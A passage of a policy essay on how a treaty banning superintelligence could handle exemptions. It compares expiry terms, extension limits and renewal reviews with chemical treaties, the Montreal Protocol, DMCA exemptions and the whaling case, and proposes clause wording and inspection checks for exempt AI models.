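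Scher and colleagues would end the ban as a whole on a condition instead of a date. It would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Unlike a date, a condition isn't met just because time passes, but an impatient government could declare it met, so the treaty needs to state who decides. If doubters still need a concession, the drafter can offer them a conference every five years to review the ban, which would stay in force unless the parties amended it.

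### How long the term should be

Most existing clauses use five years. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, which has 186 parties, bans or restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Governments that need more time can register for specific exemptions. The *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* reproduces Article 4 of the convention, under which a registration ends five years after the ban on the chemical takes effect, unless the government chose an earlier date or the parties extend it. A government that registers three years after the ban takes effect therefore gets two years.

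Article 6 of the Minamata Convention on mercury similarly gives a government five years after the treaty's phase-out date for a product, such as a mercury thermometer. The European Union's RoHS Directive, which restricts lead, mercury, cadmium and other hazardous substances in electrical equipment, allows exemptions of up to five years for most products. Medical devices and measuring instruments can have up to seven, since they take longer to redesign and approve.

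Some governments ask for shorter exemptions than they could get. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* records that Costa Rica registered to use the insecticide endosulfan on coffee for two years. The European Union, which had registered 13,000 tonnes a year of a flame retardant for polystyrene insulation, set its exemption to expire in August 2017, about two years before the usual date.

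Exemption terms can also grow longer. Before the 2023 meeting of the Stockholm parties, *Ending Toxic Exemptions*, by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, objected that some proposed exemptions for a flame retardant and a plastics additive would run until 2044. A five-year default does not help much if negotiators can write a twenty-year exception. The number of exemptions has grown too. According to IPEN's count, reported in *Ominous exemptions* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, the parties banned 18 chemicals or groups of chemicals between 2001 and 2011 and only eight between 2012 and 2022, but they added more exemptions in the second period.

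Five years is too long for AI because a fixed compute ceiling could loosen considerably in that time. A two-year term would suit the technology better, but it would not work with the Stockholm Convention's timetable. A government must file its request at least 12 months before the last meeting of the parties before the exemption expires, and the parties meet only about every two years. South Korea's requests to extend an exemption ending in June 2026 were already circulating in May 2024, so with a two-year term it would have had to apply before the exemption began. A drafter who wants short terms therefore needs to create a body with enough staff to decide within a few months.

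### What happens if nobody decides

The default rule probably matters more than the length of an exemption's term. An exemption under the Stockholm Convention ends if the parties do nothing, while one under the RoHS Directive continues as long as a renewal application is pending.

The Stockholm Convention's register of exemptions lists about 160 expired or withdrawn entries, counting each government's production and use separately. Governments have used the extension process only once, according to the convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. South Korea asked for more time for two chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, in fire-fighting foam. In 2025 the parties extended both exemptions by four years, to June 2030, according to the convention's page on the request.

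Some of the lapsed exemptions mattered to the people who used them. Endosulfan was the only product Guatemala had registered to control a beetle that bores into coffee berries, but Guatemala's exemption still ended in December 2019. Mexico's exemption for pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, ended in December 2021. It had covered 6,800 tonnes a year, nearly all of it for the United States, which uses the chemical on utility poles.

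But the count makes the clause look stronger than it is. Viet Nam made 37 of the entries, 24 of them by registering both production and use for all twelve original exempt uses of PFOS. As Down To Earth notes, a government that wants to keep a newly banned chemical can also opt out of the ban, and then it needs no exemption. The register records when a legal permission ended, which doesn't prove that people stopped using the chemical.

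A sunset clause that worked for flame retardants might not work for medical AI. Most chemical exemptions exist to give industry time to find a substitute, and they become less valuable once it has one. An exemption for medical AI would become more valuable as the systems improved, so its holders would fight harder for each extension.

The RoHS rule has a much worse record. Article 5 requires a company to apply for renewal at least 18 months before the exemption expires, and the European Commission is supposed to decide at least six months before that date. If the Commission is late, the exemption stays valid until it decides. If it then refuses, the company gets another 12 to 18 months to adjust.

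Many exemptions were due to end on the same day in July 2016. The Commission's consultants did not finish assessing 29 renewal requests, including those for mercury in fluorescent lamps, until June of that year. In December 2021 the Commission decided to end most of the lamp exemptions, but manufacturers could keep putting the common fluorescent tubes on the market until August 2023, seven years after the original date. An exemption for lead in high-temperature solder was also due to end in 2016. The Commission renewed it in 2018, until July 2021. It then stayed valid for another four years while new applications were pending, and the Commission renewed it again in late 2025.

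Under this rule a company gains years by applying, whatever the merits of its case, so every company has a reason to apply. The rule also removes any pressure on the regulator, because nothing happens when a deadline passes.

The EU had a fair reason for the rule, since a company that applied on time should not lose its permit because officials were slow. A treaty can address this by giving one six-month extension, only to holders who applied on time, after which the exemption ends even if officials have not decided.

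An AI clause must also cover what happens to the trained model after the exemption expires. A factory stops producing when its chemical exemption ends, but a trained model still exists, and someone can copy it in minutes. If the clause ends only the permission to train, the holder keeps a system that the ban would have prevented. If it ends all use at once, a hospital could lose a diagnostic tool overnight. A workable rule would stop further training on the expiry date, let the holder run the model on monitored chips for another year, and then require inspectors to watch its deletion.

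### How many extensions

The Stockholm Convention allows extensions of up to five years each, with no limit on their number, so in theory South Korea could use its foam for decades. According to the *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service, many governments had reservations about the request and the precedent it would set. The European Union agreed to it only for South Korea, according to its position on EU Monitor. This kind of peer pressure works while requests are rare, but it would weaken if thirty governments applied together.

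The Minamata Convention has the strictest rule of the three. The parties may extend an exemption once, for up to five years, and no exemption may remain in effect more than ten years after the phase-out date. The final date also applies to countries that join late. The rule is still untested because the earliest phase-out date in the treaty, for an industrial process that uses mercury, is 2018, so the ten-year limit first applies in 2028. For most products the final year is 2030, and governments may well ask for an amendment then.

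The parties to the Stockholm Convention have written a final date into at least one of their exemptions, for articles made from recycled plastic that contains certain flame retardants. The amendment, published on the Dutch government's site Officiële Bekendmakingen, requires the parties to review the need for the exemption at every second meeting and ends it by 2030 in any case. This combination would also suit AI exemptions, because the reviews can end an exemption early and the date still applies if they become a formality.

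Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention also bars governments from registering for a type of exemption once no government is registered for it. By 2015, the parties had closed the exemptions for six of the twelve original PFOS uses, including carpets, paper and packaging. In 2019, the convention's *Exemptions* decision closed the other six, along with the exemption for using the pesticide lindane against head lice. Another decision closed exemptions for endosulfan, pentachlorophenol and the flame retardant in polystyrene. An AI treaty should copy this rule, which imposes little burden because no government holds the exemption it abolishes.

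It does not stop the parties from writing a new exemption, though. At the 2019 meeting where they closed the exemption for PFOS in hard-metal plating, they also adopted a narrower one for hard-metal plating in closed-loop systems, and Norway and Viet Nam registered for it. In 2025 the parties for the first time reopened the ban on a chemical they had already listed. The chemical was UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light and which they had banned in 2023. Ethiopia proposed an exemption for aircraft, and the Stockholm Convention's *Registers of Specific Exemptions for chemicals listed in Annex A* now includes aircraft water-seal tape, adhesives and coatings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many governments insisted this set no precedent. IPEN blamed pressure from the aerospace industry and argued that the parties should not revise a ban once the science has shown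 the danger.

The next aircraft parts maker or drug company that wants a closed exemption reopened will cite UV-328 as a precedent. Drafters cannot prevent amendments, but they can set the same high voting threshold for reopening an exemption as for changing the ban itself.

| | Stockholm Convention, Article 4 | Minamata Convention, Article 6 | RoHS Directive, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual term | Five years | Five years after the phase-out date | Up to five years, or seven for medical devices and instruments |
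| If nobody decides | The exemption ends | The exemption ends | It continues while a renewal application is pending |
| Extensions | Up to five years each, no limit on number | One, of up to five years | No limit on number |
| Final date | None in general, though the parties can set one | Ten years after the phase-out date | None |
| Record | About 160 entries ended, two extended | The ten-year limit first applies in 2028 | Some exemptions lasted four to seven years past their dates |

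### Why renewals become a habit

Without a limit on extensions, temporary exemptions can become permanent, as some have in American tax law. Congress has long passed tax breaks that expire after a year or two and then renewed them in batches, which lobbyists call the extenders. It created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981, extended it about sixteen times and made it permanent in 2015. In December 2014, it renewed more than fifty expired tax breaks for that year. The renewal came too late to encourage most of the year's investment, so most of the benefit went to companies for decisions they had already made.

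Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argued in 2006 that expiry dates in the tax code do little to make Congress evaluate the provisions that expire. A temporary tax break looks cheaper under the budget rules because the official cost estimate stops at the expiry date, even if everyone expects a renewal. Each renewal also brings lobbyists and campaign donations back to the legislators who control it. On this account, legislators gain from keeping the exemption temporary, and neither they nor the lobbyists want it to end.

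Jacob Gersen, a law professor, was more favourable to temporary legislation in a 2007 article. He argued that it moves some of the political effort from passing a measure to maintaining it, and that legislators acting under uncertainty benefit from deciding again when they know more. This fits AI exemptions well, since nobody knows how capable a protein model will be in four years. But the benefit depends on legislators using the new information, which they mostly didn't do in the tax cases.

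American states have applied sunset clauses to government agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that 36 states had adopted such laws and that about a dozen had already repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies that closed were often minor boards. Texas kept its law and has a dedicated commission with its own staff. Since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged roughly 50 more, out of several hundred reviews. This suggests that a sunset clause needs dedicated reviewers, and that most of what they review will survive anyway.

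The habit is easier to resist if the parties decide on each exemption separately. A package of fifty tax breaks passes because every legislator wants something in it, and a package of AI exemptions would likewise tie a childhood cancer project to a dubious logistics model. The Stockholm process avoids this by requiring a named government to file its own request, and other governments can comment on it for months.

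A clause that combines the better parts of these examples might read:

"Each exemption under this Article ends two years after it takes effect. The parties may extend it once, by a separate decision taken before that date, for no more than two years. A pending request extends an exemption by no more than six months. No exemption may be renewed after it has ended. Nothing in this Article limits the duration of the prohibition in Article I."

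A holder who still needs the system after four years would have to apply for a new exemption, following the rules for adding a category and providing whatever proof the treaty requires. This is harsh on a successful medical project, but one that is still useful should be able to win a new vote.

### What expiry costs

Investors will ask for ten-year terms, and health ministries will support them. A new drug commonly takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, and few companies will build a research programme on a permit that might end in two. Instead of granting ten-year terms, the treaty can state that anything a company discovers under an exemption stays legal after the exemption ends. A molecule found in the first year can then go through trials for the next nine without the model. The treaty can also allow longer terms for running a finished model than for training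 a new one, since a model that nobody retrains improves much less.

Countries with little technical capacity have a stronger complaint. South Korea, a rich industrial country with the staff to prepare a case, is the only country that has used the Stockholm extension process. Iran registered for several chemicals, explaining that it had not yet established national data, and Viet Nam registered for recycled articles while it was still compiling its inventory. Registering early and broadly is a sensible precaution for such governments, but their exemptions may later lapse because nobody had time to write the extension application. Article 4 requires the parties to take account of developing countries' circumstances, but only after an extension request has arrived.

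At the 2025 meeting, African governments in particular said they still needed DDT against malaria and could not phase it out that year. They did not have to ask for an extension, because the convention sets no end date for using DDT against disease-carrying insects. Instead, the parties review the need at their meetings, and this time they concluded that DDT was still justified in a few specific settings.

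In an AI treaty, the equivalent countries would mostly be using medical models that others had trained. They would lose access when a foreign company's exemption lapsed, with no say in whether the company applied for an extension. The treaty could let any government that relies on an exempt system apply to extend the exemption, with help from the treaty's staff. This would increase the number of requests, but the time limits and the cap on extensions would still apply.

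## Renewal reviews: making holders prove the exemption is still needed

In a renewal review, the holder has to present evidence that it still needs the exemption and uses it safely, and the parties judge that evidence against criteria they agreed in advance. If the holder only had to ask again, it would keep the exemption for as long as the parties found it awkward to refuse.

When the evidence is thin, the outcome of a renewal review depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the holder must prove that the exemption is still needed, it ends without enough evidence. If the regulator must prove that nobody needs it any longer, the same lack of evidence keeps it in force, and the holder has a reason to put little on file.

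Governments have run a strict review of this kind for some uses of the pesticide methyl bromide but not for others.

### The methyl bromide procedure

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that kills insects, fungi and weeds in soil, buildings and cargo, but it also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. Governments could ask for exemptions for "critical uses".

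The parties already had a test for "essential uses" of other chemicals, such as the CFCs in asthma inhalers. They adopted it in 1992 as *Decision IV/25* (Ozone Secretariat). A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible substitute was available. Users also had to minimise their use, and they could not have new supplies if existing stocks were enough.

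A strawberry grower could hardly show that society needs methyl bromide to function. The 1997 criteria for critical uses, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, instead require that losing it would cause "a significant market disruption". They keep the conditions on substitutes, minimisation and stocks, and add that the applicant must show an appropriate effort to test substitutes, bring them to market and get them approved. Developed countries must have research programmes in place. Developing countries must show either that they will adopt substitutes once these are confirmed to work locally, or that they have applied for help in finding them.

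Farmers apply through their own governments rather than directly to the treaty bodies. In the United States, users apply by 15 September each year, and the government reviews the applications before seeking authorisation, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*. A government that nominates a use therefore endorses the case for it. A committee of specialists then recommends the full amount or a smaller one, or marks the request "unable to assess" and asks for more information. The parties to the treaty decide at their annual meeting.

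In 2004 the parties tightened the requirements for exemption requests, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*. A government that wanted further exemptions had to submit a national strategy for phasing out its critical uses, and the panel would compare each request with that strategy. Anyone who claimed substitutes were too expensive had to explain the calculation. Governments also had to summarise each request, giving the crop, the quantity and the reasons substitutes were unsuitable, and the secretariat had to post the summary online within ten days.

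The review was at its smallest in the 2024 round, when Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The authorities there would not allow the main chemical substitutes because of concerns about groundwater. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) reports that the committee met for four days in Ho Chi Minh City, put questions to Canada and provisionally recommended the full amount. This was a lot of scrutiny for one nursery, though the request was 26 per cent lower than the amount approved for the year before.

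The parties asked the panel to review the conditions on substitutes, minimisation, stocks and research, but each government determines for itself whether it meets the condition on market disruption, so applicants certify their own need. The 1992 test for essential uses did not have this gap.

### The 2004 dispute over American requests

The procedure nearly failed in its first round of critical-use requests. The parties could not agree on the amounts for 2005 at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held a special one in Montreal the following March. The United States had asked for about 39 per cent of its 1991 consumption. The treaty had limited it to 30 per cent of that level in 2003 and 2004, so American consumption could have risen in the first year of the ban. European governments in particular objected.

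Those with the most at stake came to Montreal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lists the California Strawberry Commission, the Florida Tomato Exchange, several chemical companies, Greenpeace and other environmental groups among those represented. The United States trimmed its request, according to a New York Times headline cited by Pesticide Action Network North America.

The parties set two limits for each country, one on the amount its farmers could use and a lower one on the amount it could produce or import. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3* required countries to take the difference from stocks. The American limits were 35 per cent for use and 30 per cent for production and imports. The parties approved more later that year, which brought the American total for 2005 to 9,553 tonnes out of the 10,754 requested.

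The United States also wanted exemptions that lasted several years. The parties noted the proposal and agreed to consider criteria for it, but mostly kept approving amounts one year at a time. That was fortunate, because American requests for 2008 were 40 per cent lower than those for 2005, so a three-year permit at the 2005 level would have authorised far more than American growers later asked for.

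### Two records for one chemical

The parties exempted one large group of uses from the whole procedure. Exporters and port authorities treat timber, grain, fruit and other cargo with methyl bromide to keep pests from travelling with it. According to NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, these quarantine and pre-shipment uses are exempt because the gas helps to stop invasive species from spreading. The treaty leaves them out of each country's controlled total (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). Governments have to report the tonnage every year, as the parties recalled in *Decision XXIII/5* (Ozone Secretariat), but they do not have to justify it.

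| Year | Critical uses approved (tonnes) | Quarantine and pre-shipment use (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Over 10,000 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Over 10,000 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Over 10,000 |
| 2014 | 484 | Over 10,000 |
| 2017 | 290 | Over 10,000 |
| 2023 | 53 | About 8,000 |
| 2024 | 4 | About 8,000 |

The critical-use figures come from the 2024 evaluation and include developing countries from 2015. The Ozone Secretariat (2019) reported that quarantine use had stayed above 10,000 tonnes a year for two decades. Some countries had cut theirs by 50 to 100 per cent, about 3,500 tonnes in all, but increases elsewhere offset this. The Ozone Secretariat (2023) compared 40 tonnes of critical uses with roughly 10,000 tonnes of uncontrolled ones. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) called the critical-use phase-out "virtually complete", and the last request arrived in 2025 (Technology and Economic Assessment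 Panel, *Progress Report*, 2026).

The review's direct effect was modest. For 2005 to 2013, developed countries requested about 68,700 tonnes and the parties approved about 59,000, a cut of 14 per cent. Most of the decline came from governments asking for less. Their total request for each year from 2006 to 2013 was below the total approved for the year before.

The review probably caused some of that restraint indirectly. The parties had told governments not to increase their consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. The panel had also advised the parties to refuse an exemption if similar businesses were already using a locally available, registered substitute. A grower who expected a refusal had good reason to switch before applying.

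But growers also switched because substitutes became available. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* says workable alternatives now exist for nearly all infested buildings and durable goods, and for most of the critical uses since 2005. Developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline, before they had to justify any critical use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel attributes this largely to investment projects paid for by the treaty's fund and by governments. National policy also mattered. Under the same criteria, the European Union requested no exemptions for 2009 or later, while the United States received them until 2016.

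Quarantine users have less freedom to switch from methyl bromide, because the importing country often prescribes the treatment. Uruguay's exporters, for example, had to fumigate logs with it before shipping them to India. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel expects that many countries will need the gas for a long time to treat some quarantine pests. For pre-shipment treatment, heat, cold, phosphine and several other methods are at least as effective, and the panel suggests limiting the exemption for these uses.

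New Zealand cut its quarantine use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 without any treaty review. Stricter domestic limits on exposure made fumigation more expensive, and exporters turned to phosphine and to stripping bark from logs. Some of the fumigation only moved abroad, because India now fumigates certain shipments on arrival.

The best evidence for the review comes from nursery soil, because countries have regulated the same use in different ways. Growers fumigate soil before planting strawberry runners and other nursery crops. Other countries classed this as a controlled use and phased it out through the critical-use procedure. The United States classes it as quarantine, and in 2009 the panel reported that it might account for up to 1,476 tonnes a year, about nineteen times Australia's and Canada's combined critical-use allowance for that year. American use appears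 to have fallen since, but the committee has no accurate figures, and nobody is required to supply them.

This suggests that a review matters most where substitutes exist and the holder has no reason of its own to adopt them. But a review needs a ban behind it, and for methyl bromide the deadline and the money for substitutes probably mattered more than the reviews. The falling critical-use figures also leave out illicit use. Recent surveys have found unreported uses that are neither approved nor exempt, and researchers cannot explain emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China.

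### Phone unlocking and copyright exemptions

Renewal reviews have been tested in American copyright law, where the exemption holders are mostly individuals, charities and small businesses. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in phones and cars. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, exempts groups of users whom this ban would otherwise prevent from doing something lawful.

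For the first fifteen years of the US Copyright Office's exemption reviews, applicants had to prove the need for each exemption again every time, with no presumption in their favour from an earlier grant. Organisations for blind readers had to keep returning to defend an exemption that let people use read-aloud software on locked e-books. In 2010 the head of the Copyright Office advised against renewing it because the evidence was too weak, although probably nobody involved thought blind readers' needs had changed. The Librarian of Congress renewed it anyway.

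The rule caused more trouble over phones. In 2006 the Librarian allowed people to unlock a mobile phone for use on another company's network, and in 2010 he renewed the permission for used phones. In 2012 he limited it to phones bought before late January 2013, partly on the standard ground that people had alternatives, since phone companies would unlock many handsets on request and shops sold unlocked ones. More than 114,000 people signed a petition against the change, the White House sided with them, and in 2014 Congress passed a law restoring the 2010 exemption. Legislators can overrule a reviewer who applies the criteria correctly if the exemption is popular, and an AI exemption for hospitals would be very popular.

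The Copyright Office concluded in 2017 that it could simplify renewals without a change in the law. Since the 2018 round, applicants have been able to file a short declaration that the need continues and that nothing important has changed. Unless an opponent produces meaningful evidence against renewal, the Office relies on the old record and recommends it. All the 2015 exemptions were renewed in the first round under this system.

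| Round | Exemptions granted |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 |
| 2003 | 4 |
| 2006 | 6 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 |
| 2018 | 14 |
| 2021 | About 21 |
| 2024 | About 23 |

These figures count the numbered classes in each rule, and some classes also became broader. The simplified procedure cannot explain all the growth, because the number doubled in 2015, before that procedure began. Manufacturers were putting locked software into tractors, televisions and voice assistants, and the owners wanted to repair them. But easy renewals let applicants put their effort into additions, and old exemptions rarely drop off the list.

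Critics of section 1201 think the ban is too broad and welcome the growth of its exemptions. Simplified renewal is sensible for e-books, since a wrongly renewed exemption does little harm and a blind reader's situation does not change in three years. Under a superintelligence ban, a wrongly renewed exemption could do serious harm, and an exempt AI system can change a great deal in three years, so the declaration that nothing important has changed is the one that most needs checking.

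### How reviews fail

The applicant usually controls the evidence. Under the methyl bromide criteria, a country could get new supplies only if existing stocks were insufficient. The United States reported 443 tonnes on hand at the end of 2005, counting only what remained of that year's critical-use supply. But figures on the EPA's website showed that American companies held 9,974 tonnes, down from 12,994 the year before, which was more than a year's worth of exempt use. The committee points out, fairly, that stocks are private property and may not be available to the farmers who need them, but the reviewers needed the complete figure to judge that.

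Applicants also ask for too much. The European Union requested 5,754 tonnes for 2005, the parties approved 4,393, and farmers and other users consumed 2,530. The reviewers cut the request by nearly a quarter and still approved far more than users needed. They could learn this only afterwards, from the accounts that governments with exemptions had to give of what they bought, used and had left. An AI treaty should require the same accounting, so that a holder that used a third of its training allowance can't ask for the full amount again.

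Paperwork favours large holders, such as governments and drug companies, which can assign staff to it. The three application forms in the methyl bromide handbook circulated by the Ozone Secretariat fill about 40 pages, and a university laboratory might give up a useful project to avoid completing them. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Requirements for annual reporting of critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide*, Australia proposed letting existing holders reapply on a shorter annual reporting form, and the parties asked the panel to develop a format from that proposal. Shorter forms help small holders, but they also make it easier for everyone to repeat last year's answers.

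Reviewers get tired, or at least run out of new questions. Canada requested 5.261 tonnes for its strawberry nursery every year from 2015 to 2021, and the parties approved exactly that amount for the first six years. Australia's allowance only fell from 29.79 tonnes in 2015 to 28.98 in 2022. The groundwater rules may have left Canada without a choice, and the quantities were small, but an annual review that produces the same number to three decimal places has become a formality. Canada later resumed progress, and its government set out steps to end its requests by 2026.

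A final date can restore the pressure on holders to stop relying on an exemption. In 2013 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to consider allowing California's strawberry growers enough methyl bromide in 2016 to finish moving to substitutes by the end of that year (Ozone Secretariat, Decision XXV/4). For 2017 the United States asked for only 3.24 tonnes, and the parties approved none.

### When the government has to prove its case

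Section 13 of ControlAI's draft UK bill puts the burden of justification on the government rather than on exemption holders. The Home Secretary has to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" justifying the precautions for AI developers, and review that assessment at least every six months.

The assessment must explain how regulated work could improve one of the four dangerous skills and how each precaution would reduce that risk. It must also give the evidence that the precautions are adequate together and no more restrictive than the danger requires. Developers have to comply with the precautions, but they have no equivalent duty to show every six months that their work is still safe or necessary.

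The precautions apply to everyone who develops AI, including people who have done nothing wrong, so it is reasonable to expect the government to explain why they are needed. The ban itself also doesn't depend on the reviews. But the government has to justify the precautions even though companies hold most of the relevant evidence. If a company says that a precaution is blocking a harmless medical product, the Home Secretary must find out whether that is true or risk losing the argument in court or in Parliament.

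The bill gives the government some ways to do this besides inspections. A person who gives false information to hide something relevant can go to prison for up to two years. Designated suppliers of computing power must also record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.

If assessments were due every six months, officials would write at least ten over a five-year Parliament, and they would soon be copying most of the text from one to the next. Each assessment would also give companies a chance to press for a weaker rule. An annual assessment would be better, with an extra one if inspectors find a new danger.

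A drafter can justify placing one burden on the government and another on applicants. The government should explain the general rules, and anyone who wants to do something the rules forbid should have to prove that it is necessary and safe. A treaty that made the parties re-justify each refusal of an exemption would reverse the ban in practice.

### What a narrow-AI holder could show

Suppose a national weather service has an exemption for a forecasting model trained above the ordinary compute limit. At renewal, the treaty could require the service to submit the following evidence.

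| What the holder would have to show | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| It still uses the system for forecasting and nothing else | Usage logs, and the compute supplier's own records |
| No system under the ordinary limit does the job well enough | Run smaller systems on the same forecasting test |
| No existing model would do instead | Run those models on the same test |
| It has stayed within its compute ceiling and approved data | Training code, data and chip records, with a partial rerun |
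| The system has not gained general or dangerous skills | Unannounced tests, though a low score is weak evidence |
| Nobody outside the project can copy the model | Access records and site visits, which might miss a copy already taken |
| It is trying to stop needing the exemption | Spending, staff and trial results, but not sincerity |
| Losing the system would cause serious harm | Little directly, because this is mostly a judgement |

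The comparison with smaller systems is the most useful item, because inspectors can run it themselves and the result may change between reviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that compute requirements fall threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with 10^24 FLOP. The weather service could then retrain its system under the ordinary limit and give up the exemption.

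The weather service will probably object that forecasters now expect better results. The treaty should therefore record the required standard of accuracy when it grants the exemption, and use the same standard at renewal. If the weather service wants a better model than the one it originally justified, it should have to apply for a new exemption. The treaty should also follow the Montreal Protocol panel's advice on methyl bromide and, if a similar forecasting service already does the job with a smaller system, require the holder to explain why it can't.

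But if restrictions on AI research slowed the improvement to 1.4-fold a year, the same model would still need about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, and the exemption would still be necessary. The duty to look for substitutes could also conflict with the ban. Farmers could search freely for other ways to kill soil pests, but the MIRI draft restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient to train. A drafter should specify which kinds of effort count, such as collecting better weather data, building conventional simulations or training a small specialised model, and should exclude general work on training efficiency.

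Simplified renewals would be safe if the holder had not changed the model. An inspector can check this in minutes by comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with one taken when the exemption started. If they match, the holder could file a short form covering use and security, and the inspectors would repeat only the comparison with smaller systems. Any further training would require the full review. Better prompting can improve even an unchanged model, so the inspectors should retest its skills from time to time.

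Small laboratories should not have to pay for this testing. The treaty's staff could run the tests for free, which would also prevent holders from designing their own. The staff could publish a summary of each request within ten days, as the Montreal Protocol requires, stating the holder, the purpose, the compute and why smaller systems are inadequate. The model, the training data and the security arrangements would stay confidential. A company that sells a smaller forecasting system would have a commercial reason to point out false claims in these summaries.

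Whether an exemption is still needed is the hardest question to settle, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided it for methyl bromide by letting each government decide for itself. Inspectors can't calculate, for example, how much harm a worse weather forecast would do. But the treaty could require the holder to say who would be affected and give figures, such as how many hours of warning a coastal town would lose. The parties would then have to decide in public whether preventing that loss justified the risk.

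Emergencies need a separate rule because a full review takes months. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the secretariat. The secretariat and the panel then assess the use against the critical-use criteria and report to the next meeting. The 20-tonne limit was small in 1997, but by 2015 it was nearly four times Canada's yearly allowance. An AI treaty should set its emergency limit as a fraction of the current exempt ceiling, and inspectors should hold the trained model afterwards until the parties have reviewed the case.

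A renewal clause with these features could be fairly short:

A holder seeking an extension must prove that it still needs the system for the permitted purpose, that no system within the ordinary limits meets the standard recorded when the exemption began, that its safeguards work, and that it has made reasonable efforts to stop needing the exemption. Past extensions do not count as evidence of need. Inspectors may test any claim. If the evidence remains incomplete after one request for further information, the extension is refused.

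## Scientific review bodies: who judges the evidence

How strict a renewal review is depends on who judges the evidence. If the exemption holder's own government judges it, a weak case will usually pass, because the government wants its laboratories to succeed. A treaty can assign the review to a panel of scientists instead, but it must then specify what the panel may do with its conclusions.

A review body with the power to report can state facts, such as that an exempt protein model can now write working software. One with the power to recommend can also advise the parties not to extend the exemption, though they may still do so. One with the power to decide can itself refuse the extension, as the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug. Governments readily let scientists report but seldom let them decide, so a drafter who leaves the power vague will probably end up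 with a body that only reports.

### Scientific whaling

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research. The government sets the number of whales and the conditions. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, which in practice lets them sell the meat. The article applies "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", so a later quota or ban could not limit it.

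The article became important when the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, halted commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Japan stopped commercial hunting in the Antarctic in 1987 and began a research programme there the same year. That programme killed about 6,700 minke whales over 18 seasons. A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005. It roughly doubled the annual minke target to 850 and added targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

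Governments had to send proposed permits for scientific whaling to the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee, which could review them and comment. In 2005, dozens of its members declined to review JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic research programme, because the committee had not yet assessed the results of the first. The commission passed a resolution urging Japan to withdraw the plan, but Japan issued the permits.

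Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010, and the Court decided the case, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, on 31 March 2014. The judges held that a government's own opinion could not settle whether its whaling was for science. They declined to define scientific research, although Australia had offered four criteria, and they accepted that Japan's programme, JARPA II, broadly involved research. They also asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

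Japan did badly on this test. It had hardly studied whether researchers could get the same data without killing whales, and it had not clearly explained the larger targets. Its ships caught only 103 minke whales in 2012/13, and only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks over the whole programme. Japan kept the targets unchanged and said the smaller catches still produced useful science, which suggested to the judges that it had never needed to catch 850 minke whales a year. The programme had no end date. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's objectives. Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme.

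The Court found, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits fell outside Article VIII, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit the permits for scientific review, even though the programme broke the moratorium. Judge Hisashi Owada dissented, arguing that the Court should not have assessed the programme's scientific merits.

Japan cancelled the next Antarctic hunt and then proposed a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. A panel of experts convened by the Scientific Committee concluded in 2015 that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales. Japan began the programme that December anyway and took 333 whales in each of four seasons. It had also excluded disputes about research on marine life from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In December 2018 it announced that it would leave the commission. It resumed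 commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019, the day after its departure took effect, and no longer hunts in the Antarctic.

The Court's test would suit AI exemptions well. A reviewer could ask whether a medical model needs the amount of compute requested, whether the developer tried anything smaller, and whether the results match the plan. But the judgment came 27 years after the first permits, and the lawsuit alone took four years. In that time, a fixed compute ceiling could loosen 81-fold at the threefold annual rate.

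Scientists need to apply the exemption test before the work begins, and the treaty should bar governments from granting exemptions to their own nationals. The treaty also needs a clause on disputes that no party can opt out of while it remains a member.

### The Stockholm review committee

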